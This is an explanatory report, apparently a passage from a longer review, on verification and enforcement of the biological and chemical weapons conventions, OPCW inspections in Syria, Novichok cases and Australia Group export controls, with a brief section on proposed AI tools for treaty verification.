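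Nuclear deterrence could reduce the appeal of biological weapons in two ways. A nuclear power doesn't need them, and a country without nuclear weapons may fear a nuclear reply if it uses them. The British and American decisions fit the first, and Iraq's restraint in 1991 may fit the second. But two of the three documented programs since 1975 belonged to states with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal, and South Africa was building a small one during Project Coast. Most countries without biological weapons have no nuclear weapons either, so a nuclear deterrent of their own cannot be why they abstained.

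Of the three, low usefulness probably accounts for most of the early decline, since it was already a factor before the treaty existed. The BWC then made the decision harder to reverse, because a future American president who wanted the weapons back would have had to break the treaty or withdraw from it instead of just signing an order. This benefit is modest, but it could last a long time and does not depend on inspectors.

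### The protocol that failed

After the Gulf War, many members wanted to give the BWC a way to check compliance. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, such as declarations, satellite monitoring and visits to facilities. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. Members then negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. In March 2001, the chair, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages.

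The draft's tools were meant to work in sequence:

1. Each country would declare its most relevant sites, such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence facilities and vaccine plants.
2. A new international organisation would study the declarations and visit some of the declared sites, choosing them partly at random.
3. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, other members could ask for an explanation and, if necessary, a visit to clear it up.
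4. If a member suspected an actual breach, it could request an investigation at short notice, including at a site that nobody had declared.

Random visits would have reached only declared sites, and a government was unlikely to declare a secret weapons plant. The visits would mainly have made it riskier to hide weapons work inside a legitimate facility, as the Soviet Union had done. To find a separate secret site, members would have needed both the investigations and intelligence on where to send the investigators.

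On 25 July 2001, the US ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, because so much biological equipment is dual-use, and would not deter a country determined to cheat. He also said that it would put American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The drug industry had been raising the concern about confidential information since the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994.

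Supporters of the draft replied that Mahley was judging it by a standard no agreement could meet. They thought it would make cheating harder and more expensive, and give governments a recognised procedure to follow when they suspected a violation. Some pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the provisions Mahley now called too weak. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the US was running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet biological bomblet. Critics suspected that the US government had wanted to avoid declaring such work.

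The Soviet experience supports Mahley's argument about detection, since visitors to dual-use sites usually came away with suspicions but no proof. His argument about deterrence was weaker, because it considered only the most determined cheats. A government that was merely tempted to cheat might decide against it if it had to maintain a cover story for foreign visitors over many years. The protocol probably would not have made the BWC verifiable in Mahley's sense, but it probably would have been better than nothing. It is harder to say whether it would have justified the burden on companies and biodefence laboratories, because no country ever tried it.

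The other members could have continued without the US. Guthrie (2025), reporting on later BWC meetings, writes that some delegates called for this, but that the negotiations stopped because they ran by consensus. In December 2001, the US proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and a conference of the members broke up without an agreement.

### What members use instead

Members' annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, are still the main source of regular information. According to Guthrie, members had submitted 117 reports for 2025 by 9 December, the sixth record in a row. Those reports came from 62 percent of the membership. In every year before 2021, no more than half of the members reported, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*. Members disagree about whether they have to report, since the reports are "politically binding" but have no legal force.

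Nobody at the BWC has the job of compiling or analysing the reports, either. Members last changed the reporting forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a UN meeting transcript. An honest report can reassure the neighbours of a country with a large biodefence program, but a false one is unlikely to be caught unless another government studies it.

Guthrie reports that a proposed working group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year for 20 days of meetings, roughly 30 percent of the BWC's annual budget. This implies a total budget of only about $2 million a year.

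Members have rarely used the formal procedures for complaints, and have held only two formal consultative meetings under Article V. Cuba requested one in 1997, after it accused the US of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. Russia requested the other in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine, claiming that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. The US and Ukraine replied that the laboratories were for public health, and the meeting ended in September without an agreed finding.

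Russia then became the first country to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted in favour. The US, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so the proposal would have failed even without the veto, which people usually describe as the weakness of Article VI. Most of the Council did not find the complaint convincing enough to support. Still, the procedure gave Ukraine no formal way to clear its name. A BWC inspectorate with some reputation for neutrality might have been able to visit the laboratories and report on what they did.

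Since then, Russia has also blocked much of the treaty's ordinary business. Members' annual meetings are supposed to manage the budget and the work between review conferences, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. From 2023 to 2025, the annual meetings did little more than set dates because Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part, and in 2025 the chair opened and closed the meeting on the same day.

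### The Working Group

The current attempt to strengthen the BWC began in 2022, when a review conference set up a Working Group with 60 days for substantive talks. The group is supposed to recommend what the next review conference, in 2027, should do, but it cannot create an inspectorate.

Its draft report would create two new bodies, one to advise on science and technology and another to promote peaceful cooperation. It would also set up a separate group on compliance and verification. This group already had clear consensus support by February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but delegates disagreed about what it should discuss. The US wanted it to look only at Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy any they have. Other countries wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise of peaceful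 exchange in Article X. Delegates also argued over whether every verification measure has to be legally binding or whether voluntary ones could be useful too.

The share of agreed text rose from about half in December 2025 to 75 percent in February 2026 and 93.5 percent in August. These figures may overstate how close the talks are to success. All the agreement is provisional, so a country can withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the whole report fails. The chair warned in February that the remaining passages might be the hardest. In August, delegates agreed on almost all the points about what the verification group could discuss, after borrowing language from Article I. But they were still divided over export restrictions, the powers of the annual meetings, and whether the new bodies would have to decide everything by consensus.

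Requiring consensus lets any single country stop the others. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Guthrie notes the irony that some delegations now insist on consensus in all future work, although consensus allowed the US to end the protocol talks in 2001.

The Working Group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that the process "risks imploding" if they fail. Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum might work better. In a personal comment for CBW Events, Guthrie calls the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice because its remit would include investigations of alleged use.

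Success would not bring inspections soon. The 2027 conference would still have to adopt the recommendations, and could reopen them. The verification group would then have up to 80 days of meetings before the following conference in 2032, and members might start to negotiate an actual agreement only after that. Guthrie reports that some people at the December 2025 session pointed out that a new BWC organisation would be a decade or more away even if negotiations on a legal instrument began at once.

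In the August 2025 talks, most delegates who spoke about methods wanted countries to begin with declarations to an international body, as in the draft protocol. Everyone seemed to accept that no verification system is perfect, but nobody said how much imperfection they would tolerate, which is what the US and its critics had disagreed about in 2001.

### Verification by artificial intelligence

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Washington had resisted verification for more than two decades, and some specialists saw an opportunity. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised BWC members to use the political opening and spend less time analysing the details of the proposal.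 The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also welcomed the idea.

According to The Trench, the president spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the government published no plan. It also submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings that December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva at which Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, listed ways AI could help, such as by helping governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flagging worrying research and improving the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only at the end, and did not connect it to AI.

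By August 2026, the proposal had become more modest. The US and Germany held a side event at the Working Group's session, listed by UNODA as "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". According to its description, the event would cover practical near-term uses of AI and what else might be possible once the models are more mature and have more data to analyse. In the negotiations that week, the American delegation raised questions about whether verification should be legally binding.

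The modest version could be useful. If nobody at the BWC compiles the annual reports, software could translate them, compare them with earlier years and point out gaps. It could also compare them with published research and trade data, which is roughly how UNSCOM caught Iraq importing too much growth medium. But while an AI system can suggest where to look, inspectors would still need the right to go there, as UNSCOM's inspectors had in Iraq.

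Governments that don't trust one another would also have to trust a shared system. Guthrie asks whether countries would let it learn from classified information, which might then leak, and whether they would accept its conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them. A wrongly accused government would want to see the evidence, and even a guilty one would say the system had made a mistake.

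## The chemical weapons ban, which has inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives international inspectors a right of access, which the BWC does not. It has 193 members, slightly more than the BWC. Members of both treaties make similar promises about similar weapons, so comparing the two is the closest we have to an experiment on the effect of inspections. The comparison is far from clean, because chemical weapons are easier to find and count than biological ones.

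Like the BWC, the CWC defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone means to use its toxicity to kill or harm people. This includes poisons from living organisms, such as ricin, so both treaties cover toxins.

### How the inspections work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the system. A new member first declares any chemical weapons it has and any factories that have made them. It must then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch and check the amounts against the declaration. It must also destroy the factories or, with the OPCW's permission, convert them to civilian use.

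The treaty also covers civilian industry, because an ordinary chemical plant could make weapons or their ingredients. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for ordinary purposes. Governments must declare the plants that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals, as well as many other plants that make organic chemicals. The schedules guide inspections but don't limit the ban, so a government that uses chlorine as a weapon violates the treaty even though chlorine is not on any schedule.

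Each year, inspectors visit a sample of the declared plants. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at general chemical plants and 11 at Schedule 1 facilities. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites as of 2014. If the number is still similar, inspectors would visit the average site about once in 25 years, although they visit the most sensitive plants much more often.

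These routine visits are cooperative and are meant to check that what governments and companies declare is correct. A group that secretly makes nerve agent, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did before the treaty took effect, declares nothing, so catching it is a job for the police.

For undeclared sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government has no right to refuse, though it can cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

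As far as anyone has reported, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

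Governments have some good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The accuser has to say where to look, which may expose a spy, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim it has been cleared. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, which leaves time to move things. And since no government has ever made a request, the first one would seem especially hostile.

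The OPCW has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025), and employs roughly 500 people. Its budget is more than 40 times the BWC's, and its staff is more than 100 times the size of the BWC's support unit.

### The declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, the US destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, everything its members had declared up to then. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the US nearly 30,000, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so the two countries accounted for almost all of the total.

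The US and the Soviet Union had both started to give up chemical weapons before the CWC existed. In 1985, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its stockpile, which was old and deteriorating. In 1990, the two countries agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The agreement never took effect, but if it had, they would have destroyed about 60,000 of their 70,000 tonnes without the CWC. However, it too provided for inspections, because neither government would rely on the other's word. Inspectors probably did little to make the two governments want to disarm, but they made it easier for each to destroy its entire stockpile.

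India may be better evidence that the treaty changed what a government did. In 1992, India and Pakistan jointly declared that they had no chemical weapons. When India joined the CWC in 1997, it admitted to a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009. It might have kept the stockpile secret if it had expected nobody to check. But India also had a commercial reason to be a member in good standing, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members.

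Some old weapons still have to be destroyed. Japan abandoned many chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, so the OPCW has no right to inspect anything there.

### Syria

Syria is the hardest test the inspectors have faced. In August 2013, during the civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people (more than 1,400 by the US government's count). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, but it joined the CWC the next month to avert American airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took out of the country in 2014 for destruction. It also declared 27 production facilities, and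 the OPCW later verified that all of them had been destroyed.

Syria's declaration was incomplete, and inspectors soon noticed. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that OPCW staff had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only 7 of them by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

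Meanwhile, the attacks continued. In April 2017, sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Its helicopters also dropped chlorine cylinders on several towns.

At first, the OPCW on its own could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible, but it ended in 2017 when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, members voted to give the OPCW its own team to do this. In 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave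 Syria 90 days to declare the rest of its program. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

BWC members could hardly have done the same, because they decide by consensus and Syria or Russia could have blocked every step. But the OPCW was slow. It did not publish its report on an October 2016 helicopter attack that injured 35 people at Kafr Zeita until January 2026, more than a year after Assad lost power.

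Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to get rid of any remaining chemical weapons. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the old government had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW suspects that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. Some resembled the weapons used in Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, according to the Swiss news report *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, from cash.ch. In July, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria then destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction there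 since 2014.

Even when a government cooperates, inspectors can lose track of what they are looking for. In August 2025, experts from Assad's old program told them about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

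The inspectors' main problem under Assad was that they lacked former insiders who were free to talk and a government that would let them search properly. They had substantial formal powers, since the 2013 decision that set up the Syrian mission let them inspect undeclared sites that another member had linked to the program. Similarly, Libya joined the treaty under Muammar Gaddafi in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but his successors found more chemical weapons after he fell in 2011.

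Still, the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably saved lives. Neither Assad's forces nor the Islamic State group, which also used chemical weapons in the war, could use that stock afterwards. No later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. We can't know how Assad would have used the chemicals if he had kept them. He gave them up under threat of airstrikes, so the inspectors deserve only part of the credit.

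### Novichok and the war in Ukraine

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after coming into contact with the poison. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia after exposure to an agent from the same family. The British government blames Russian operatives for the Salisbury attack, and Russia denies involvement in both cases.

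Laboratories working for the OPCW supported the British and German findings about the chemicals, but the OPCW did not say who was responsible. Novichoks were not on the schedules in 2018. Members added them in 2019, the first time those lists had been changed. The change helps inspectors know what to ask about, but an assassin needs so little nerve agent that a state could keep enough without anything resembling a stockpile, so the destruction of 40,000 tonnes is almost no evidence of whether a government can still poison one person.

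Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a toxin first discovered in a frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that killing someone with any toxic chemical, from an animal or a laboratory, violates the CWC, and that the BWC could apply as well. So a government that suspects a toxin poisoning can turn to an inspectorate with its own laboratories, which it couldn't do under the BWC alone.

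In Ukraine, both sides accuse each other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW has visited three times at Ukraine's request and confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. The CWC allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare. In November 2026, Ukraine published an investigation that blamed Russian forces. Britain endorsed that conclusion in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the UK's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

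For now, it can't, because the OPCW's standing power to name culprits covers only Syria. Extending that power to another country would take a decision by the members. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its staff also cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. The same limit applies to Sudan, where there are also allegations of chemical attacks. In March 2026, the director-general said he had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more there.

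The organisation is also short of money. Members approved only 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from the usual target of 241, although India argued in *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters* that the budget could cover all 241. By November, about a quarter of the year's budget had not arrived, mainly because the US had not paid its full share, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said the OPCW would pause operations in December to revise its plans, and that the pause would affect deployments to Syria. An inspectorate can therefore lose much of its capacity even if the treaty doesn't change, and the OPCW's shortfall came just as it was finding hidden weapons.

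### Did the inspectors make the difference?

Inspections are one of several possible reasons why the chemical and biological weapons treaties had different results. The chemical treaty, which has inspectors, got rid of 72,000 tonnes of weapons, but the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history under the biological treaty, which has no inspectors.

One difference is that chemical weapons are easier to count than biological ones. A large attack takes tonnes of chemicals, so armies stored them in bulk, in stockpiles that fill guarded depots and take years to destroy. To replace a destroyed stockpile, a government needs factories and large supplies of ingredients. An inspector who watched a biological stockpile being destroyed would learn much less, because the government could regrow it.

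Chemical weapons also leave better evidence. Making them requires large amounts of particular ingredients, and traces can last for years. In August 2025, for example, inspectors in Syria took samples from decaying buried barrels, and the samples still contained a chemical warfare agent. As the visits to Soviet institutes showed, the evidence at biological sites is more ambiguous. It is also easier to remove. In the 108 hours that a challenge inspection allows, a government could easily get rid of a few cultures but could not dismantle a nerve agent factory.

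The treaties also started with different problems. Armies used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War, and Iraq used them repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s. Several countries therefore had large arsenals to give up when the CWC opened for signature in 1993, whereas few had biological arsenals when the BWC opened in 1972. The tonnage destroyed under the CWC partly reflects how many chemical weapons existed.

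Finally, inspectors mostly go where governments let them in. Negotiators finished the CWC just after the Cold War, with help from chemical companies, which took part in trial inspections. The drug industry gave the failed BWC protocol no such support. Countries that accept inspectors have often already decided that they don't want the weapons, and would probably have kept their promises without inspections. Comparing inspected and uninspected countries therefore tends to exaggerate what the inspectors achieved.

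The CWC is strong evidence that inspectors can confirm the destruction of weapons that a government admits to having. A biological inspectorate would have little work of this kind, because no government admits to having biological weapons. It would have more use for the skills OPCW staff developed in Syria, such as checking a declaration against documents, interviews and samples to show that it doesn't match the evidence. They had serious doubts about Syria's account by 2014, a decade before Assad fell. But early doubts are only useful if governments act on them, and Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons for years after the OPCW first raised them.

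## Export controls on pathogens and equipment by the Australia Group

Export controls are meant to make it harder for a weapons program to buy what it needs abroad, before there are weapons for inspectors to find. Forty-two countries and the European Union coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that is not based on a treaty.

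The Group dates from the Iran–Iraq war. In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries began requiring licences to export such chemicals. But their rules differed, and buyers were soon trying to get around them, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985.

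*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) dates the group's extension to biological weapons to 1991, while the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* puts it no later than 1990. In 2002, the members decided to guard against terrorists as well as states.

### How the controls work

The members keep five common lists. Two cover ingredients for chemical weapons and equipment for chemical plants. The other three cover biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Each government writes the lists into its own law. A listed item can still be exported, but only with a licence.

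A company in an Australia Group country that wants to export a large fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, applies to its own government for permission. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. They should refuse if they conclude that the buyer wants the fermenter for a weapons program or for terrorism, or that the risk of diversion is significant. No other member can overrule their decision.

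Members tell one another when they refuse an export licence, so that the buyer can't just try another country. Under their "no undercut" policy, another member may license an essentially identical sale only after consulting the government that refused. That government can't veto the sale. The policy also covers only sales to the same recipient, so it depends on officials recognising a buyer who reapplies under another name.

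The guidelines also contain a "catch-all" for goods that are not on any list. If a government tells an exporter that an item may be for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence for it. An exporter who already knows this must tell the government. The no-undercut policy does not apply to catch-all refusals. The Group encourages members to share information about these refusals, but another member can approve the sale of the same item without consulting the one that refused.

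The Group decides by consensus, so a single member can block a change to its control lists. Even so, Brockmann considers it the most consistent of the four multilateral export control groups at agreeing such changes. It is the only one without Russia as a member, and disputes over the invasion of Ukraine have slowed the other three. The Group agreed, for example, to control machines that automatically synthesise peptides (short chains of amino acids), and the United States implemented that decision in a 2024 rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*.

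New members also need the consent of every existing member, and they must belong to both the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and have working export controls. Since 2007, only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined. Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have declared that they follow the guidelines without being members (Australia Group, 2026), but nobody checks such declarations.

China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Brazil have neither joined the Australia Group nor made a declaration, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China's absence probably matters most for supply, because its biotechnology industry is large.

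### What Iraq bought

Iraq is the best-documented test of export controls, because UN inspectors later reconstructed its purchases. In the 1980s, it bought strains of anthrax and other bacteria from culture collections in the United States and France, which supply laboratories worldwide. The US government licensed the American shipments. Iraq also imported 42 tonnes of growth media (nutrients for bacteria), and UN monitors found 22 tonnes still unused, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. These imports later exposed the weapons program. Officials arranged contracts for Al Hakam, the main production plant, through other Iraqi organisations, which hid the real customer from suppliers.

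In 1988, Iraq tried to buy large fermenters for Al Hakam, but the suppliers could not obtain export licences. Iraq turned to fermenters from a domestic veterinary laboratory instead. Licensing also prevented it from buying some specialised dryers.

Iraq's case is good evidence that refusing a licence can obstruct a weapons program, but weaker evidence for the Australia Group's effectiveness, because national governments refused the licences under their own rules at least a year or two before the Group's biological controls. Iraq would presumably have produced more with the equipment it wanted, but nobody can say how much more, and what it had was enough to arm missiles.

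After the Gulf War, UN sanctions restricted Iraq's trade far more tightly than the Australia Group could. Even then, suppliers could not cut off growth media completely, because hospitals use them to diagnose infections. According to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, Britain issued eight licences to export growth media to Iraq in less than a year, all for medical use. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found that Iraq had also decided in the 1990s to make its own. The investigators had no direct evidence that Iraq used the home-made media to grow anthrax, but the decision shows how a country can respond to controls by replacing imports.

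Most other public cases involve chemicals, and they tend to be failures, because those are the cases journalists and courts uncover. In the late 1980s, after the Group had formed, a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The scandal led governments to tighten their controls considerably. In 2019, a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the necessary licences. Successes are harder to find because companies rarely publicise lost sales and governments keep their refusals secret.

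### Secret refusals and missing evaluations

Brockmann describes members' exchange of licence refusals as strictly confidential, so outsiders don't know how many licences members refuse, which buyers they turn down, or how often a member consults the one that refused and then makes the sale anyway. The slide deck *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020) describes refusal rates as very low.

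A low refusal rate may mean that the controls hardly burden legitimate trade, but it doesn't show that they stop purchases for weapons programs. Those buyers may not apply for a license at all, either because the controls deter them or because they have found a supplier elsewhere, and the refusal rate would be the same in both cases. Even a complete list of refusals wouldn't show what the rejected buyers did next.

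No published evaluation appears to have measured whether the Group has prevented weapons programs or made them smaller. In its 40th anniversary statement, the Australia Group (2025) called its work "successful international cooperation", but this is the members' assessment of themselves. Brockmann cites work suggesting that countries with comprehensive export controls became more trusted partners in high-technology trade. That finding concerns the controls' economic cost rather than their effectiveness, and countries that adopt controls may have been building up such trade anyway.

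Export licensing could also help governments notice a weapons program, even if they rarely refuse a licence. Licence applications leave records that investigators can use, as UN inspectors used suppliers' sales records in Iraq, and the Group's members meet to compare what they know about illicit buyers. The secrecy makes this benefit hard to confirm too.

### The dispute over peaceful trade

Many developing countries think the Group's controls conflict with the BWC's promise of peaceful exchange in Article X, which also requires members to avoid hampering one another's economic development. Critics ask why a country that has given up biological weapons should depend on the approval of a group it can't join without the consent of every member. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have been especially vocal, and they make the same complaint about American sanctions. During the protocol negotiations of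 the 1990s, some countries wanted to end all restrictions on transfers between BWC members, while others wanted a body that could rule on refused transfers.

The Group's members reply that the BWC itself requires controls, because a government can hardly obey Article III's ban on assistance if it doesn't know what its companies are exporting. They also say their guidelines are not meant to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons or to terrorism.

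That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because almost any fermenter could contribute to a weapons program. The test for refusing a licence is narrower, since officials must find a weapons purpose or a significant risk of diversion. If members apply this test honestly, most peaceful buyers are unlikely to be refused. But importing countries can't check whether members do, because of the secrecy, and a country that thinks a refusal was political has no neutral body to appeal to.

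The two sides also disagree about who should carry out Article III. Exporting countries think the duty belongs to each government separately, so each has to judge its own exports. The other side thinks the BWC's members share the duty and could reasonably set up a common procedure for reviewing refusals. Exporting countries are unlikely to change their view, because a common procedure might require them to explain a refusal based on secret intelligence or approve a sale they thought dangerous.

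China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the Group's members voted for any of them, though India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, then the only country to have declared that it follows the guidelines, voted for all three, which suggests that a government can apply the controls and still share some of the complaints about them.

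Transfer controls were still in dispute when the BWC's Working Group met in Geneva in August 2026. The chair removed economic and trade sanctions from the agenda of the open sessions, and India and Norway led private talks on sanctions and refused export licences. CBW Events reported during the session that the facilitators saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". On the last day, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, which they had made easier to accept by recalling what earlier review conferences had said. They accepted one of its sub-paragraphs and left the other open. The text did not settle whether an importing country can challenge a refusal.

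### Resolution 1540

The Australia Group cannot control what countries outside it export. The UN Security Council tried to fill this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made governments more worried about terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution requires every UN member to "develop, review and maintain appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" over goods related to these weapons.

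Many more countries have introduced export controls since then, with help from training programs run by the EU, the US and others. Brockmann reports that most of them use some version of the Australia Group's lists, often by copying the EU's combined list. This is probably the clearest change the Group has contributed to. Countries that had no say in writing its lists, such as Singapore and the Philippines, now use them as a common standard. The resolution also made export controls more politically acceptable, and criticism of them became quieter until China revived it at the General Assembly.

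However, governments can disagree about what the resolution means by "appropriate" and "effective", and a new law achieves little without trained customs officers and prosecutors who are willing to bring cases. The number of countries with such laws therefore overstates how many can stop a suspicious shipment. The resolution is aimed at terrorists and other non-state groups, so it does little to stop a government from buying for its own weapons program.

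### Other suppliers, ordinary goods and information

Export controls work best at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a technology pass through and that few suppliers control. The chemical and biotechnology industries have spread widely since 1985, so a buyer refused by one of the Group's members now has more alternative suppliers. Before members list an item, they consider whether other countries already sell it. If it is easy to buy elsewhere, controlling it mainly costs their own companies business. The controls also do little against a country with a large industry of its own, as the Soviet Union had.

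Much of the equipment also has ordinary uses. Drug companies and food producers use fermenters, and hospitals need growth media. A broad list would make licensing officials review too many harmless applications, while a narrow one leaves many items to the catch-all rule, which works only if someone already suspects the buyer.

Information is harder to control than physical goods, which customs officers can inspect, because a design or a set of instructions can cross a border by email. The Group's guidelines cover intangible transfers of technology, but governments interpret them differently when a company stores controlled data on servers abroad. The controls also generally exempt published information and basic research, and Brockmann notes that concern has shifted toward know-how that spreads through international scientific cooperation. AI poses a similar problem, because chips have to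 be shipped but a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

The members have been discussing these problems for years. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024), they discussed DNA synthesis at their June 2024 meeting, because a laboratory that can order a pathogen's DNA may not need to import a sample. In June 2026 they discussed intangible transfers again, along with artificial intelligence, but their public statement announced no specific new control on either.

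## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001

The treaties and most export controls target governments. Much of the evidence on what smaller groups and individuals can do comes from two cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, spent years trying to kill people with biological weapons but apparently never harmed anyone with them. In 2001, someone killed five people in the United States with a few letters containing anthrax spores. The FBI traced the spores to an American defence laboratory.

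### Aum's money, aims and failed attacks

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. At its peak, it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. It collected donations, sold expensive courses, assembled computers and extorted money from towns that didn't want it as a neighbour. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995.

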